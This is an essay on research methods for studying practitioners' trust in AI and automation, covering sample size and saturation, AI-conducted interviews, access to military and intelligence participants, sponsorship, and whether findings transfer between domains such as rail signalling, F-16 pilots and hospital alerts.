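Braun and Clarke see information power, an idea from Malterud and colleagues (2016), as a useful alternative. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants the study needs. By this standard, eight long interviews with experienced users of one tool might provide more relevant information than 80 short ones about AI in general. The idea is helpful for planning, but it does not produce a number, and it is hard to use as a check afterwards because almost any researcher can say that their interviews were rich.

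### Does the MITRE list show saturation?

Dorton and Stanley do not claim that their 67 cases are exhaustive, but they take the merging of 101 items into 53 as a sign of "a relative level of saturation". The merging shows that the cases overlapped. To judge saturation, we would need to know when further cases stopped adding new items.

If the first 40 cases supplied all 53 items and the other 27 added none, that would be good evidence of saturation. But if new items kept appearing at a steady rate, about four for every five cases, ten more cases would add about eight more items. Either pattern could end with 101 items merged into 53.

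A statistical shortcut that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, makes the gap clearer. It estimates the chance that the next mention will be of a new item as the share of mentions so far that are of items mentioned only once. If each of the 101 items counts as one mention, as few as five items could have come up only once (with the other 48 coming up twice each), or as many as 52 (with one other item coming up 49 times). The chance of a new item could therefore be anywhere from about 5 percent to about 50 percent. Dorton and Stanley could narrow this range by publishing the number of cases behind each item.

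The amount of merging also depends on the researchers' judgement. They merged items if the questions had similar wording or seemed likely to get similar answers. A team that merged more freely would have a shorter list and, by this reasoning, more saturation, without having learned more about trust.

To show saturation, Dorton and Stanley would need a curve of the number of new items each additional case adds, like the one in Guest and colleagues' data. They should fix the rule for merging items before they start counting, because otherwise they could flatten the curve by merging more as they went. They should also average the curve over many random orders of the cases, so that one unusual case near the end doesn't distort it. If the list were saturated, the number of new items would fall almost to zero and stay there for a long time. Even ten cases in a row with nothing new would be compatible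 with about one case in four still having something to add.

The interviews, the earlier publications and the database would each need a separate saturation curve. The database incidents mostly involve members of the public, so a list could be saturated for news reports of harmful AI and still miss much of what matters to intelligence analysts. The curve for the interviews would show whether the eighth interview added less than the first.

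### A hundred drivers

One way to get a larger sample is to study a system that many people use. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers about Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving, both of which need constant supervision. The interviews took place over Zoom between February and June 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average. Private drivers aren't practitioners, but they described using their own cars on real roads, where their mistakes could kill people.

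Reading so many transcripts closely is slow, so Nordhoff and Hagenzieker combined reading with software. They read the interviews and identified 29 factors that affected trust or the feeling of safety. They gave each factor a set of words, such as "explain", "reason" and "why" for explainability. The software counted a factor when at least two of its words appeared within about ten words of each other, and also counted how often the factor appeared near words for trust or safety.

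These counts are hard to interpret. Words for software updates appeared with words for high trust 167 times, although there were only 103 drivers, because the analysis counted every mention and one driver can mention updates many times. Guest and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many people expressed an idea. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also conclude that the factors were more strongly associated with feeling safe than with trust, based on about 3,300 matches for safety and 1,200 for trust. But their interview guide had seven questions about feeling safe and only four about trust, which may explain much of the difference. More interviews with the same guide would have the same imbalance in questions.

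The best reason to interview 100 people instead of 30 is to find rare factors, and the study also gave up part of that advantage. It counted a factor only if at least five participants mentioned it. This rule protects against building a theory on one odd remark, but a factor that 3 percent of drivers would mention had only about a one in five chance of making the list.

Recruitment was a larger problem. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found drivers through social media groups and then asked them to suggest others. Their sample was 91 percent male and 30 percent engineers, and used the systems almost every day. None of the drivers distrusted Autopilot. In a random sample of 103, that would be strong evidence that no more than about 3 percent of users distrust it. Here, it is probably because people who distrust Autopilot tend not to use it every day or join groups to talk about it.

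The most useful finding, which did not require the software, was that most drivers understood they had to supervise the car, but many misused it anyway. One described writing an entire email at the wheel of a car that had no camera monitoring the driver. This gives designers reason to doubt that explaining a system's limits will prevent overreliance, even if they don't know how many drivers do the same.

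### Interviews run by AI

Language models can now conduct interviews. Anthropic (2025) had a version of its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, about how they used AI at work. Each interview was a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. Claude helped to plan the questions, adapted them during the interviews, and helped human researchers to analyse the answers.

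Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79 percent of the scientists' interviews. With 125 people, the Wilson interval is about 71 to 85 percent, which is far more precise than any estimate from nine stories. But Anthropic had told the interviewer that its goals with scientists included learning about "trust levels, and barriers to adoption", so some scientists may have talked about trust because the interviewer asked them to. The same doubt applies to the naval stories, and a larger sample would not remove it.

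Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms, though all of them had another main job. It acknowledges that such people may be more positive about AI or more experienced with it than other workers, and that talking to an AI about AI may have changed their answers. In the interviews, 65 percent of participants said AI mainly worked with them rather than doing tasks for them, but in Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, the figure was 47 percent. The two groups were different, so the gap does not prove that anyone misdescribed their own behaviour.

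Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, was a much larger study, in which Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7 percent. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but this sample included only Claude users who had accepted an invitation. It excluded people who had lost trust in Claude and closed their accounts, who would have been among the most useful to interview.

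Anthropic has since begun inviting a new random sample of Claude users each month to talk about their work, and published the first results in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Random invitations are an improvement, although people can still ignore them. Anthropic had to run a separate survey of the general public to hear from people who do not use AI at all.

AI interviewers may also be worse at following up. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a person or an AI about times when they had needed help with their studies. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text from each student. Two coders, who weren't told which interviews the AI had led, rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The ratings showed no clear difference, but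 with so few students the experiment could have missed a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. *AInterviewer* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports average ratings of 3.8 for the human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI.

The comparison favored the AI in one way, because the human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and typing their questions made them slower than an experienced interviewer would be in person. But it also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the researchers used a small model that ran on their own computers and was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. On the first day the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages about something else, so the team discarded its interviews from that day and revised the system. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, perhaps because a machine is easier to ignore than a person.

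Software professionals and students in Brazil had similar complaints about a more capable system. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, had 66 of them talk to a customised version of ChatGPT for 10 to 15 minutes. Ninety-one percent rated the experience positively, but 29 percent said that the questions were generic, 29 percent that the AI was not sensitive enough to their answers, and 27 percent that it did not go deep enough. These figures cover only people who finished the interview, and the researchers did not record how many gave up. They also collected only the AI's summary of each conversation, so if a summary did not mention a factor, they could not tell whether the participant had never raised it or the AI had left it out.

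Shallow interviews can still uncover a factor in less total time than deep ones. Suppose that a factor has affected 20 percent of practitioners, and that a quarter of those affected would mention it in a 15-minute AI interview, while three-quarters would mention it in a 100-minute interview with an expert. For a 95 percent chance of hearing about it at least once, researchers would need 59 AI interviews or 19 expert ones. The AI interviews would take less than 15 hours in total, and the expert ones almost 32.

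But some things, such as the cues that the neonatal nurses relied on, may not come out in a short interview. If a short interview can never reveal a factor, then p is zero, and even 80,000 interviews will miss it. Researchers could use the AI to ask many practitioners whether a particular event has ever made them gain or lose trust in a system, and then have an experienced interviewer talk to a random selection of those who say yes for two hours each.

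## Who can be reached, and how does access shape the findings?

Researchers can use an AI interviewer to invite thousands of people who use a commercial chatbot, but it won't get them into an air base or an intelligence agency. To study trust in such places, they need an insider to give them access and usually a funder to pay for the work. The insider and the funder can both influence whom the researchers meet and what they can publish.

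### How one team reached the test pilots

Koltai and colleagues describe step by step how they got access to the test pilots of Auto-GCAS, the F-16's collision avoidance system. The core of the team worked at a university in Los Angeles and knew little about test pilots, a small, close community that outsiders seldom study.

Access also influenced the choice of system. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) studied Auto-GCAS engineers in a companion paper, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. They write that they chose Auto-GCAS because it takes control away from the pilot, it had a 30-year history to learn from, and the team already had working relationships with the people in charge of it. Relying on existing relationships is sensible, but it makes researchers less likely to study a system whose developers don't know them or don't want them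 around.

Contacts in the government then got the researchers onto four Air Force bases, arranged for them to follow test missions from the first briefing to the debriefing, and helped recruit the 15 pilots.

The team could not pay the pilots, who participated as part of their Air Force duties and had little time. It had planned two-hour interviews but cut them to one hour by moving some questions to an online questionnaire that pilots could fill in whenever they liked. This probably brought in pilots who would never have spared two hours, but it left less time for stories and follow-up questions.

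Koltai and colleagues, who had 18 months for the whole project, learned the pilots' technical language and the system's complicated history, and joined pilots for meals and social events after work. They believe this effort earned them the pilots' respect.

Some of the paper's co-authors worked for NASA, the Air Force Flight Test Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which all helped develop the system. The study might not have happened without such people, but a pilot who thought the programme was a mistake might have been wary of telling them.

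### Permission to ask

A university team that wants to recruit US service members usually needs the agreement of both the military and its own ethics board. Michigan State University counts access to military personnel for recruitment as Defense Department support, so a study can fall under the department's rules even if the military pays nothing. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, a defence official must agree before a sponsored project starts, even if the university has judged it exempt from full ethics review. Substantial changes to an approved study need a new scientific review, so a team that wanted to replace half of each interview with a questionnaire, as Koltai and colleagues did, might now have to wait.

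Other rules protect service members from pressure to join studies. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance* (2022) bars officers from influencing their subordinates' decisions or attending their recruitment. *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements*, a checklist for research under the Defense Department's instruction on human subjects, describes an independent ombudsperson who attends recruitment and checks that researchers explain that taking part is voluntary. The checklist also prohibits paying people for taking part while on duty, with some exceptions.

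Even with these protections, the chain of command can still affect who takes part. Researchers may need a letter of support from the commander, and some military sites have required volunteers to get a supervisor's written permission. A pilot who dislikes a system the commander champions may prefer not to ask for that permission.

### Who is missing

People who volunteer an unpaid hour to talk about a system probably have stronger opinions of it, good or bad, than people who decline. Koltai and colleagues do not report how many pilots declined, and that number can matter a great deal. Suppose researchers invite 50 analysts to discuss a tool, 20 accept, and 16 of those trust it. Trust among the volunteers is 80 percent, but among all 50 it could be anywhere from 32 percent, if everyone who declined distrusts the tool, to 92 percent, if they all trust it.

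People who have stopped using a system are harder to find than current users, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose an agency gives a tool to 100 analysts. Forty come to distrust it, and 30 of those stop using it. A researcher who interviews every current user will find 10 sceptics among 70 people, or 14 percent, although 40 percent of the original group distrust the tool. The 30 who stopped may also be the people who could best explain what is wrong with it.

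Dorton and Stanley heard from some people who had stopped using a tool. One had abandoned a search tool because it returned too many results, many of them irrelevant. Another had given up one that handled Boolean operators (words such as AND and NOT that narrow a search) differently from every older system they knew. But the interview guide begins with a question about an AI technology "you work with", which may lead people to overlook tools they gave up long ago.

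Work schedules also determine who takes part. The study of British rail signallers, for example, covered only late afternoons, so it cannot show whether a tired signaller leaves more to the automation at four in the morning.

Koltai and colleagues hoped to include foreign pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS, but could not recruit any. All 15 participants were white and born in the United States. A few of them suggested that pilots from the Soviet bloc or East Asia would comply more readily with automation because their cultures value conformity. Koltai and colleagues consider this worth exploring, but because it is only a belief that some American pilots hold about foreign ones, it is almost no evidence of how foreign pilots behave.

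The system also had opponents, who Koltai and colleagues thought might have spread false rumours about it. The project's participants were test pilots, engineers and the programme's managers, so the researchers were unlikely to hear the opponents' side.

### Who pays, and who chooses the sites

The organisation that grants access often also pays for the research. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should tell senior officials that AI contributed to an assessment. In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) thank analysts from unnamed British, American and international agencies.

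| Study | People reached | Who paid or commissioned it | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koltai and colleagues | 15 test pilots | US Air Force, through NASA | No review mentioned |
| Niedober and colleagues | 15 engineers, 12 of them interviewed | US Air Force, through NASA | No review mentioned |
| Lyons | About 500 F-16 pilots and 70 F-22 pilots | US Air Force | Approved |
| Dorton and Harper | Intelligence staff, with nine naval stories | Partly the US Army | Approved March 2021 |
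| Dorton and Stanley | 8 users of AI | Not stated; done at MITRE | Approved April 2023 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 30 people in interviews and focus groups, 16 in an exercise | Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ | No review mentioned |
| Toniolo and colleagues | Analysts from unnamed agencies | US Army Research Laboratory and UK Ministry of Defence | No review mentioned |

A sponsor has more influence over a study's question than over its results, and nothing in these publications suggests that a sponsor changed the results. Hughes and colleagues set out to learn how analysts should communicate intelligence that draws on AI, which takes for granted that agencies will use AI. In the foreword, the head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee write, "We must harness the potential of AI." Hughes and colleagues recommend training for decision-makers to "build their trust"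 in assessments informed by AI. A team that began with the failures of AI in intelligence might have put more weight on training decision-makers to withhold trust. Still, Hughes and colleagues also ask about an "appropriate level" of trust, describe many ways in which AI could amplify analysts' errors, and call for formal accreditation of the systems.

Employers can also influence who takes part. Lyons's team included the F-22 pilots at the request of Air Combat Command, which oversees much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, but the public slides include only the F-16 results. There may be an ordinary reason for this, such as differences between the aircraft, but readers cannot tell whether the F-22 pilots felt the same way.

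A hospital manager or vendor asked to suggest a site will naturally think of one with keen staff and working equipment. The resulting study may describe that site accurately and still make the system's use elsewhere look better than it is. For example, some F-16 units flew with Auto-GCAS switched off, and a researcher whose hosts chose only units that used it would have missed them.

### What readers cannot check

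Before researchers publish a study of military or intelligence work, a government office may have to approve the text. Dorton and Stanley got clearance only about five weeks after their first draft. Neither their report nor Dorton and Harper's article records whether reviewers removed anything. Researchers and participants may also leave out sensitive details before the text reaches a reviewer.

In one of Dorton and Stanley's examples, a military user complained that an AI provided plenty of information but left people to work out for themselves why it had declared something hostile. The published quotation replaces the reasons with "[Criteria A], [Criteria B]". Readers can understand the complaint about the display, but they cannot judge whether the criteria were sensible or whether a trained operator should have known them already.

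The account of the carrier incident has similar gaps. Dorton and Harper do not name the ship or the software, date the event only to "several years ago", and do not say which participant told them the story. The watchstander, the supervisor and the Tactical Action Officer might have disagreed sharply about who was at fault, and another researcher has no way to find the other two and ask.

Hughes and colleagues attribute one point to a dated interview with a "government participant." The label protects the speaker, but it could describe either an analyst who uses an AI tool or an official who reads the resulting assessment, and the two have different reasons to trust the tool.

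### What participants risk

Practitioners who say they ignored a safety system, or accepted its output unchecked, may be admitting to a breach of procedure. A pilot could lose the right to fly, and a doctor could face a complaint or a lawsuit. Even if there are no formal consequences, their colleagues may think less of them.

Removing names does not always keep participants anonymous. One test pilot told Koltai and colleagues that he felt more comfortable flying lower with Auto-GCAS, which some of his colleagues would have regarded as misuse. In such a small community, someone might recognise him from that remark. The group also included only one woman, so attributing a quotation to "a female test pilot" would have identified her to everyone who knew the programme.

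The MITRE guide has participants make up a descriptive title of three words or fewer for the AI, so they can describe their experience in full without naming the product. For military research, Florida Atlantic University's guidance provides for a research monitor who can remove people from a study or stop it. Private interviews are safer than focus groups because a researcher cannot promise that other participants will keep what they hear confidential. Researchers may have to report a serious danger to patients or the public, and they should explain this before the participant starts talking.

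Researchers can also protect participants by asking what their colleagues do. Two of the test pilots had worked with Auto-GCAS long enough to see changes in how others flew, and they could describe those changes without incriminating themselves. Such accounts are second-hand, though, and people may be quicker to notice recklessness in others than in themselves.

### Other ways in

Adding sites helps most when different people choose them. Koltai and colleagues visited several bases but gained access through the same circle of contacts, so the visits may have shared a bias. Each additional site requires travel, another commander's support and perhaps another ethics review.

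Interviewing former users is the best remedy for survivor bias. An employer's login records could show who has stopped using a tool, but asking for those names would tell the employer whom the researchers wanted to interview. Researchers can more easily and discreetly ask each current user to pass an invitation to someone who has stopped. But former users may remember less, and the version they rejected may no longer exist.

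When the real work is secret, researchers can study an unclassified exercise that resembles it. Hughes and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise about election security for 16 senior officials, using invented outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier so that they could publish what happened without exposing a real system. The officials were more willing to trust AI-based findings when other, non-AI sources supported them. But no election depended on the officials' answers, they had no experience of the imaginary system, and they may have behaved differently because they were being observed, as Hughes and colleagues warn. The exercise is better evidence of what officials want to know about an AI system than of how far they would rely on one.

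An insider can often reach people whom an outsider cannot. Lyons works for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and few university teams could have surveyed and interviewed fighter pilots for three years. But participants may see an insider as a representative of their employer, and the insider may share assumptions that an outsider would question. An outside partner could code the transcripts independently, but will need a clearance if the interviews are classified.

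Researchers can use incident databases without going through a gatekeeper, and the databases include people who cannot be interviewed. One of Dorton and Stanley's cases concerns a driver who died in an autonomous vehicle after expressing great trust in it. But the databases contain only harms that someone reported, so failures of secret systems will seldom appear. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss further difficulties, including uncertain dates and reports, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

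All these remedies take time or money, but almost any team could publish how many people it invited, who suggested them and how many refused. Koltai and colleagues explain who helped them and how, which is more than many papers report, but without the number of refusals, readers can't tell how unusual their 15 pilots were.

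## When does a finding from one domain hold in another?

A hospital could not predict how its nurses will respond to a new alert system by studying F-16 test pilots, even with a perfect random sample of them. Sampling lets researchers generalise from the people they interviewed to others like them, but nurses do different work with a different machine.

### Populations, theories and settings

Polit and Beck (2010), writing for nursing researchers, distinguish three models of generalisation. The most familiar is statistical generalisation, which extends a finding from a random sample to the population it came from. None of the incident studies sampled at random, so none can support a statistical claim such as "Most US intelligence analysts lose trust in tools they do not understand".

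Robert Yin, a leading writer on case studies, argues that they are "generalizable to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes", in a 2009 passage quoted by BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods. In his entry for the *Encyclopedia of Case Study Research* (2010), he calls this analytic generalisation and divides it into two steps. Researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur. The carrier incident doesn't show how many ships have misleading displays, but it fits a theory that people give a label too much weight when they don't know the rule behind it. Researchers could use that theory to look for the same problem wherever software applies worst-case labels, perhaps in baggage screening.

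Yin also advises researchers to collect evidence on rival explanations. According to Smaling's *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization*, Yin's approach includes choosing some cases in which the researcher expects the result not to occur. For the carrier theory, one such case would be a ship whose display does show the rule. If its watchstanders reported just as many false threats, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

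Transferability is how far someone can expect a finding from one setting to hold in another specified setting. It is one of four criteria that Guba (1981) proposed for judging naturalistic research, and Morse (2015) describes it as the equivalent of external validity, or generalisability, in quantitative work. Researchers supply a "thick description", detailed enough for readers to compare the setting with their own. According to UConn's guide to research methods, whoever applies the finding is responsible for demonstrating that it transfers from the sending context to the receiving one. Lincoln and Guba (1985, quoted by Statistics Solutions) wrote that the researcher need not provide "an index of transferability", only the information that lets others judge.

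It is sensible to let readers judge whether a finding transfers, since researchers in a signalling centre cannot know every hospital where their paper might be read. But the claim that it transfers may then go untested. A manager can decide that a ward resembles a signalling centre, buy a system on that basis, and never find out whether the resemblance mattered. An EdTech Books guide to qualitative research calls transfer an empirical question but leaves readers to answer it by comparing the two contexts. That comparison only produces a prediction, which somebody still has to test.

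Readers also need to know which similarities between domains are relevant. A signalling centre and a hospital ward both have screens, shifts and lives at stake, but these may have nothing to do with why signallers trusted their software. A theory of what caused that trust helps readers identify the relevant similarities.

### What a single case can do

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) defends generalising from one case if the researcher chooses it well. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It picked one workplace that followed every safety rule instead of sampling many. If workers there had brain damage, workers at more careless sites probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls such a workplace a critical case. He also cites Karl Popper's example of one black swan refuting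 the claim that all swans are white.

Most claims about trust describe tendencies rather than universal rules. For example, one analyst who trusts a tool they don't understand does not refute the claim that users trust a system more when they understand it.

Choosing a critical case also requires knowing a lot about it beforehand. Flyvbjerg picked the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if political power could defeat planning in Aalborg, it could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local chamber of commerce was also unusually powerful. This made Aalborg an extreme case, and he could not draw the conclusion he had planned.

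Fighter pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, the F-16's collision avoidance system, could mislead a reader about how readily office workers would trust automation. Pilots learn to rely on themselves, so they seem the least likely people to accept a machine that takes the controls. But the designers of Auto-GCAS made it interfere as little as possible. An office worker whose software rewrites documents unasked might reasonably be less tolerant than a fighter pilot.

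Critics also say that case researchers tend to find what they expect. Flyvbjerg replies that researchers who do intensive case studies typically report having to abandon their first ideas. This happened to some extent in the F-16 research, where the team was surprised to find that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation. Still, Flyvbjerg's evidence is largely case researchers' reports about themselves, which would leave out any bias they never noticed.

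### Do other people shape trust everywhere?

Dorton found that people other than the user affected intelligence professionals' trust in AI. Two later interview studies report something similar in very different settings.

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions. Five of those affected had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that other people influence trust more than the system's features do. Developers said that clients who trusted the development team trusted its product before it existed, and that earlier users' experiences reassured new users. One job applicant wanted employers to at least disclose that they were using AI. Several interviewees valued certification only if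 they trusted the organisation that issued it.

For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at 12 organisations that build, adapt, sell or use language models. Twelve interviewees said they would trust a component only if they also trusted the organisations involved with it. Sometimes interviewees relied on their trust in a company instead of judging its product. One product manager who had a long relationship with a supplier wondered whether it should be "a 'trust but verify' situation" instead.

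The broad finding therefore holds in all three settings, but it covers several different mechanisms.

| How other people affect trust | Intelligence staff | Vereschak and colleagues | Balayn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| They provide evidence about quality | Another intelligence cell confirms a threat | A domain expert confirms a recommendation | Another company already uses the service |
| They take the place of evidence | An analyst trusts a tool because the team does | Clients trust the developers before there is a system | An old relationship carries over to a supplier's new language model |
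| They have power or interests of their own | No example among Dorton's 27 interactions | An applicant wants employers to disclose their use of AI | Employees suspect their company of putting profit first |

The last row may reflect who took part. Job applicants never see the software, so they can hardly judge it by its features, and they have good reason to think about the employer who does see it. Analysts use their tools directly and can compare outputs with other intelligence. The conclusion that people matter more than features might therefore hold for those affected by decisions but not for those who use the tools.

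Another weakness of the developers' accounts is that they describe customers' trust rather than the developers' own, because Vereschak and colleagues asked the developers how they established other people's trust in their AI. A chief executive who spends a lot of time reassuring clients may well overestimate how much reassurance matters.

Balayn and colleagues took more care not to prompt people, and avoided asking directly about trust in language models. But they did ask about relations with others in the supply chain, and they analysed the answers using theories about trust within and between organisations, so it is less surprising that they found so much trust of that kind. Forty-eight of the 71 participants worked for just two companies that provide language models.

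A narrower claim would be more useful than "other people matter", which is likely to be true of any workplace. One candidate is that people who cannot yet judge a system base their trust in it on their trust in whoever built or recommended it. Some analysts did this, and so did F-16 test pilots who respected the engineers. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, found the same pattern among users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Most knew that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology had made the app, and one named the lab's work as the reason for trusting it.

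If that explanation is right, reputation should matter less as people gain experience of their own, but none of these studies measured whether it does. The product manager's doubts suggest that reputation may still matter as much, because a long relationship can also lead people to stop checking.

### Does understanding matter more than reliability?

British rail signallers who intervened least rated their understanding of the software higher than other signallers did, but they did not rate the software's competence higher. Evidence from intelligence work and fighter aircraft only partly supports the conclusion a designer might draw from this, that explaining a system is more important than improving it.

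| | Rail signallers | Intelligence staff | F-16 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experience | At least five years with the system | Varied, with some users unsure how a tool worked | Long flight training, but many knew little about Auto-GCAS at first |
| Reliability | Good in normal conditions, poor in disruption | Varied between tools | Good in the test pilots' view, with a new type of nuisance later |
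| Time to check | Often enough to step in beforehand | Sometimes enough to consult colleagues or other data | None for an unconscious pilot |
| What went with trust or reliance | Understanding | Understanding and performance | Performance and personal benefit |

A plausible explanation is that some users have time to check the system and others don't. Signallers and analysts who know a system's weaknesses can step in early or use it only for what it does well. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot use any knowledge of the software, so only its record of working matters. Understanding the software still helped F-16 pilots on the ground and in ordinary flight, where they learned to predict the new nuisance and worried about it less.

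Differences in reliability probably matter too. Intelligence staff described many tools, some far better than others, so performance had more chance to stand out than among signallers who all used the same system.

Training explains less than the signalling researchers suggested. They proposed that it made the automation's competence matter less to trust, but F-16 pilots also train rigorously, and their trust was related to the automation's performance. An operator's skill is a good substitute for automation only if the operator has a chance to use it.

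This explanation fits the table, but others would too, because three settings are too few to separate three causes. The studies also measured importance differently, so some of the apparent difference between domains may come from their methods. The rail study compared questionnaire answers between groups, the intelligence study counted what came up in stories, and the pilot study related survey answers to one another.

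A better test would stay within one domain. Researchers could ask signallers the same questions about decisions they had minutes to check and decisions they had only seconds to check. If time explains why pilots differ, understanding should predict intervention well when signallers had minutes and poorly when they had seconds. If it predicts intervention equally well in both cases, the difference must have another explanation.

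### The same people, a different task

A domain may be too broad to generalise about, because trust in an AI can vary within it. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a bird identification app, in the summer of 2022. Most thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten, and they generally said they trusted it, but they often checked its answers. They were more sceptical when a bird was rare in the area or hard to tell apart from others, and some compared their recording with the app's reference recordings or asked experienced birders.

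The researchers then described two situations with higher stakes. In one, a vet needs to know the species of a sick bird before deciding on treatment. In the other, a game show contestant can win or lose money by identifying birds and may use only one source of help. Some participants would not use Merlin for the sick bird, although they trusted it on their walks. Others thought it was worth trying if someone also checked elsewhere.

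The sick bird scenario had high stakes, but it was also a harder case, so it does not show that high stakes alone make people reject AI they otherwise trust. Participants pointed out that sick birds are often young ones, which are difficult to identify, and that Merlin's training data probably included few of them. One reasoned that if a vet couldn't identify the bird, Merlin couldn't either. In the game show scenario, some participants would choose Merlin for a recording and another source for a photograph. They were matching the tool to the task, and the study cannot separate that from caution about the stakes. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants' decisions had no real consequences.

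Birding is a poor critical case for a hospital, because people who check an app's answers when only a hobby is at stake won't necessarily check when a patient is. Many birders enjoy working out what they have seen, and they can take as long as they like. The breast radiologists in the US teaching hospital could not take that long, and they often dismissed the AI's marks after a glance.

Knowing about birds was also more useful than knowing about AI. Participants had no public information about how Merlin worked, but those who knew birds could often spot a doubtful answer. One who didn't know birds said the app had been perfect "as far as I know". "Understanding" can therefore mean knowing the subject or knowing the software. The rail study could not easily separate the two, because experienced signallers know both the railway and the software. A hospital that hires people who know medicine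 but have never seen its alert system would get only the first kind of understanding.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks across professions more directly. The study is based on interviews between October 2023 and October 2024 with 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five of the 16 were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. The study examines adoption, defined as choosing to use a tool regularly, so its results are only indirect evidence about trust.

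Participants in journalism, law and the public sector described using AI to find, organise and analyse information. Those in medicine said that clinicians seldom used it to search patients' histories, even though it could save them a lot of work. When it came to adapting a message to its audience, participants in medicine were positive about AI that put medical text into plainer language, but nobody mentioned this use in law. Doctors therefore can't be summed up simply as cautious about AI, or lawyers as keen on it.

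One explanation Yu and colleagues give is how easily people can detect a mistake. A participant in the public sector said that a wrong spreadsheet formula is noticeable because it doesn't work. Nothing similar alerts the reader when a summary of a patient's history leaves out an allergy. Another explanation is liability. One participant in medicine asked whether algorithms had malpractice insurance, since doctors would otherwise be blamed for following them.

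These explanations are more likely to transfer than the pattern itself, which rests on very few people. If 30 percent of lawyers used AI to adapt their messages, there would still be a 49 percent chance that neither of two lawyers interviewed did so. The tasks also differed across professions, since writing a spreadsheet formula has little in common with searching legal files for evidence. The interviews ended in 2024, so clinicians' habits may have changed since then.

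### From rail signalling to a hospital alert

Suppose a hospital plans to install software that monitors patients' vital signs and test results and alerts a nurse when someone may be getting dangerously ill. A manager who has read the signalling study expects nurses to rely on the software more wisely if they are taught how it works.

The first task is to say how understanding might have helped the signallers:

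1. The signaller sees the software make many decisions, and soon sees how each turns out.
2. He learns which situations it handles badly.
3. He recognises such a situation as it develops.
4. He steps in when he needs to and leaves the software alone otherwise.

The study did not establish this sequence, so the hospital is borrowing a plausible theory along with a fairly weak result.

Each step needs certain conditions, which the manager can look for on the wards.

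| Condition | Signalling centre | Hospital ward | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent decisions with quick, clear results | Trains soon run well or badly | Results may take days, and treatment hides what would have happened | Mostly not |
| Failures that follow a pattern | Poor choices in disruption | Perhaps false alerts just after surgery | Unknown, but past records could show |
| Stable software | In use for decades | The supplier may update it | Only if the hospital controls updates |
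| Long experience with the system | At least five years | New to everyone, with some temporary staff | Not at first |
| Time and means to step in | Can set a route before the software does | Can examine a patient, but may be busy with others | Sometimes |

The two systems also differ in that the signalling software acts unless someone stops it, while the alert only prompts a nurse to act. A signaller who does nothing is relying on the software, but a nurse who does nothing after an alert is ignoring it. The nurse can also rely on the system when there is no alert, by assuming the patient is well. A lesson about when to intervene does not carry over until the manager has decided which of these behaviours corresponds to intervening.

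The finding does not transfer directly, because nurses would lack the feedback from which signallers learned. But nurses should become better at telling real alerts from false ones if the hospital explains what triggers alerts and regularly tells them how earlier ones turned out.

To test this, the hospital could provide the explanations and feedback on half its wards, chosen at random. It should first check that nurses on those wards had learned something, by showing them sample patients and asking whether the software would raise an alert. If they did no better than nurses on the other wards, the teaching would have failed and the theory would remain untested. Clinicians who did not know what the nurses had done would then review the records and decide which alerts were real.

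In a hypothetical set of 200 alerts, 40 are real. Without the teaching, nurses respond by going straight to the patient for 32 of the 40 real alerts (80 percent) and 96 of the 160 false ones (60 percent). Nurses who discriminated well would respond to at least as many real alerts and fewer false ones, perhaps 80 percent and 40 percent. If nurses who had passed the check instead responded to 60 percent of the real alerts and 40 percent of the false ones, the gap would still be 20 percentage points. They would be responding less often without being any better at telling real alerts from false ones, and patients would be worse off. That result would refute the claim that the finding transfers if it held up across enough wards to rule out chance.

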